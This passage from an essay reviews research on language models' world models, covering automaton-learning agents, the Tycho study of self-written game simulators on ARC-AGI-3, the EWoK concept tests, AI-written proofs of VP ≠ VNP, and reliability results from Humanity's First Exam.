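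Some agents failed because they hadn't asked the right questions. In other runs, the agent had collected enough answers for a standard algorithm to work out the automaton, but could not do so itself. Agents also asked more redundant questions as runs went on. After about 60 queries, even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most consistent model in this respect, used roughly one query in five to ask for something that earlier answers already implied.

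L* is a textbook algorithm, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, but no agent's queries exactly matched those of a classical algorithm. This looks like the gap between stating the rules of chess and applying them. The algorithms keep an exact record of every answer and check it before each query, while the agents had to find what they needed in a growing transcript. The comparison is a fair test of what the models can keep track of unaided, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can write code, since they could write L* and run it.

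### Simulators that agents write themselves

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) let agents write code in a richer version of the same task. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Every action counts towards the score. The agents could write a Python simulator with four functions, which set up the state, updated it after an action, drew the grid, and reported whether the player had won or lost. The system then compared the simulator's drawings with everything the agent had seen so far.

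In the simulator written for GPT-5.6 Sol for one game, an orange patrol would move out of the player's way. In the game itself, the patrol exploded when the player walked into it from the side. A helper agent added a rule for such collisions and checked that the program now reproduced all 168 recorded moves used in the test. It then searched for a route to the goal and found a 12-action route that worked. Correcting one rule changed the whole plan, as crossing out a street on the map did in the town example.

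The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on all 25 public games. A score of 100 means roughly that the agent completed every level in no more actions than a typical person. The last column gives the share of moves for which every cell prediction the simulator made was correct.

| Who built or repaired the simulator | Score | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | – |
| The player, when it chose to | 85.36 | 13.9% |
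| A helper agent, when the player asked | 88.49 | 16.2% |
| A helper agent, automatically after errors | 83.07 | 88.1% |

Of the three arrangements with simulators, the one whose simulators were by far the most accurate scored lowest. One reason is that a simulator can be right about how things move and wrong about the goal. In a game about a gripper and blocks, the helper that worked on request reported that its simulator matched the recorded moves exactly, but no one had yet seen what counted as winning. The player planned for one plausible goal after another and used 314 actions without finishing a level. But automatic repair completed all eight levels of that game, and each arrangement had only one run. The differences among the three arrangements could easily depend on the choice of games. The advantage of a simulator on request over no simulator is better supported, at 9.4 points with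 a 95% interval of 4.0 to 15.8.

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with two GPT-6.2 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. All four averaged at least 98.68 under every arrangement, even without a simulator. Self-written simulators had previously raised scores on these games, but now they mainly saved actions. With a helper agent, the GPT-6.2 models used 4–6% fewer actions than without a simulator. The Claude models almost never built a simulator in Tycho's format themselves, but they used 6–14% fewer actions when the system built one automatically. Automatic repair also cost about three to five times as much as leaving the simulator to the player.

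The newest models also do well on games that aren't public, using a minimal interface with no simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.51% on these games in March 2026, and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2%, compared with 100% for people. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would explain some of the improvement, but the models still had to work out each new game's rules while playing.

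### Hard theorems and easy questions

A model that succeeds on unfamiliar games may still lack a firm grasp of basic concepts. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) tests concepts such as "help", "deceive", "left" and "right" with 4,374 items from 11 domains. The objects, people and places in the items are interchangeable, which makes it harder for a model to answer from familiar phrases alone. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" applies the same idea on a much smaller scale.

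All 20 open models, which had between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters, did worse than people. They were best at social interactions and social properties, and worst at physical and spatial relations. This may be because people write a great deal about helping and deceiving each other, but rarely about whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. The overall scores are a poor guide to today's best models, which are far stronger. The differences between domains are more informative, because one general model of everyday situations should have produced more even results.

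Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Nobody had published a proof, so the models can't have recalled one. They also had to apply rules of inference correctly through a long argument, not just state them. This rules out the view that language models only retrieve stored facts and phrases.

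The proofs are weaker evidence about world models. Mathematics suits a system that writes its state down, since the definitions are exact and everything established so far is on the page. According to Aaronson, both proofs also come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. A model could excel at this work and still lose track of a state that nobody has written out, such as a chess position after 30 moves. Proving a theorem also takes only one successful attempt, however many fail, while a world model should give right answers every time.

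Kelly and colleagues at Google tested that kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people, but they built them from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, these five averaged 86%.

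A system that answers from scattered associations would do worse under this stricter standard, because small changes in wording would trigger different associations. But random errors would also lower the score. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get five in a row right 86% of the time. So the drop alone doesn't show that the variants confused the models.

Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that miscounts the chairs in a photograph may still reason correctly from the wrong count, much as the taxi network could have a good map but be wrong about where the taxi was.
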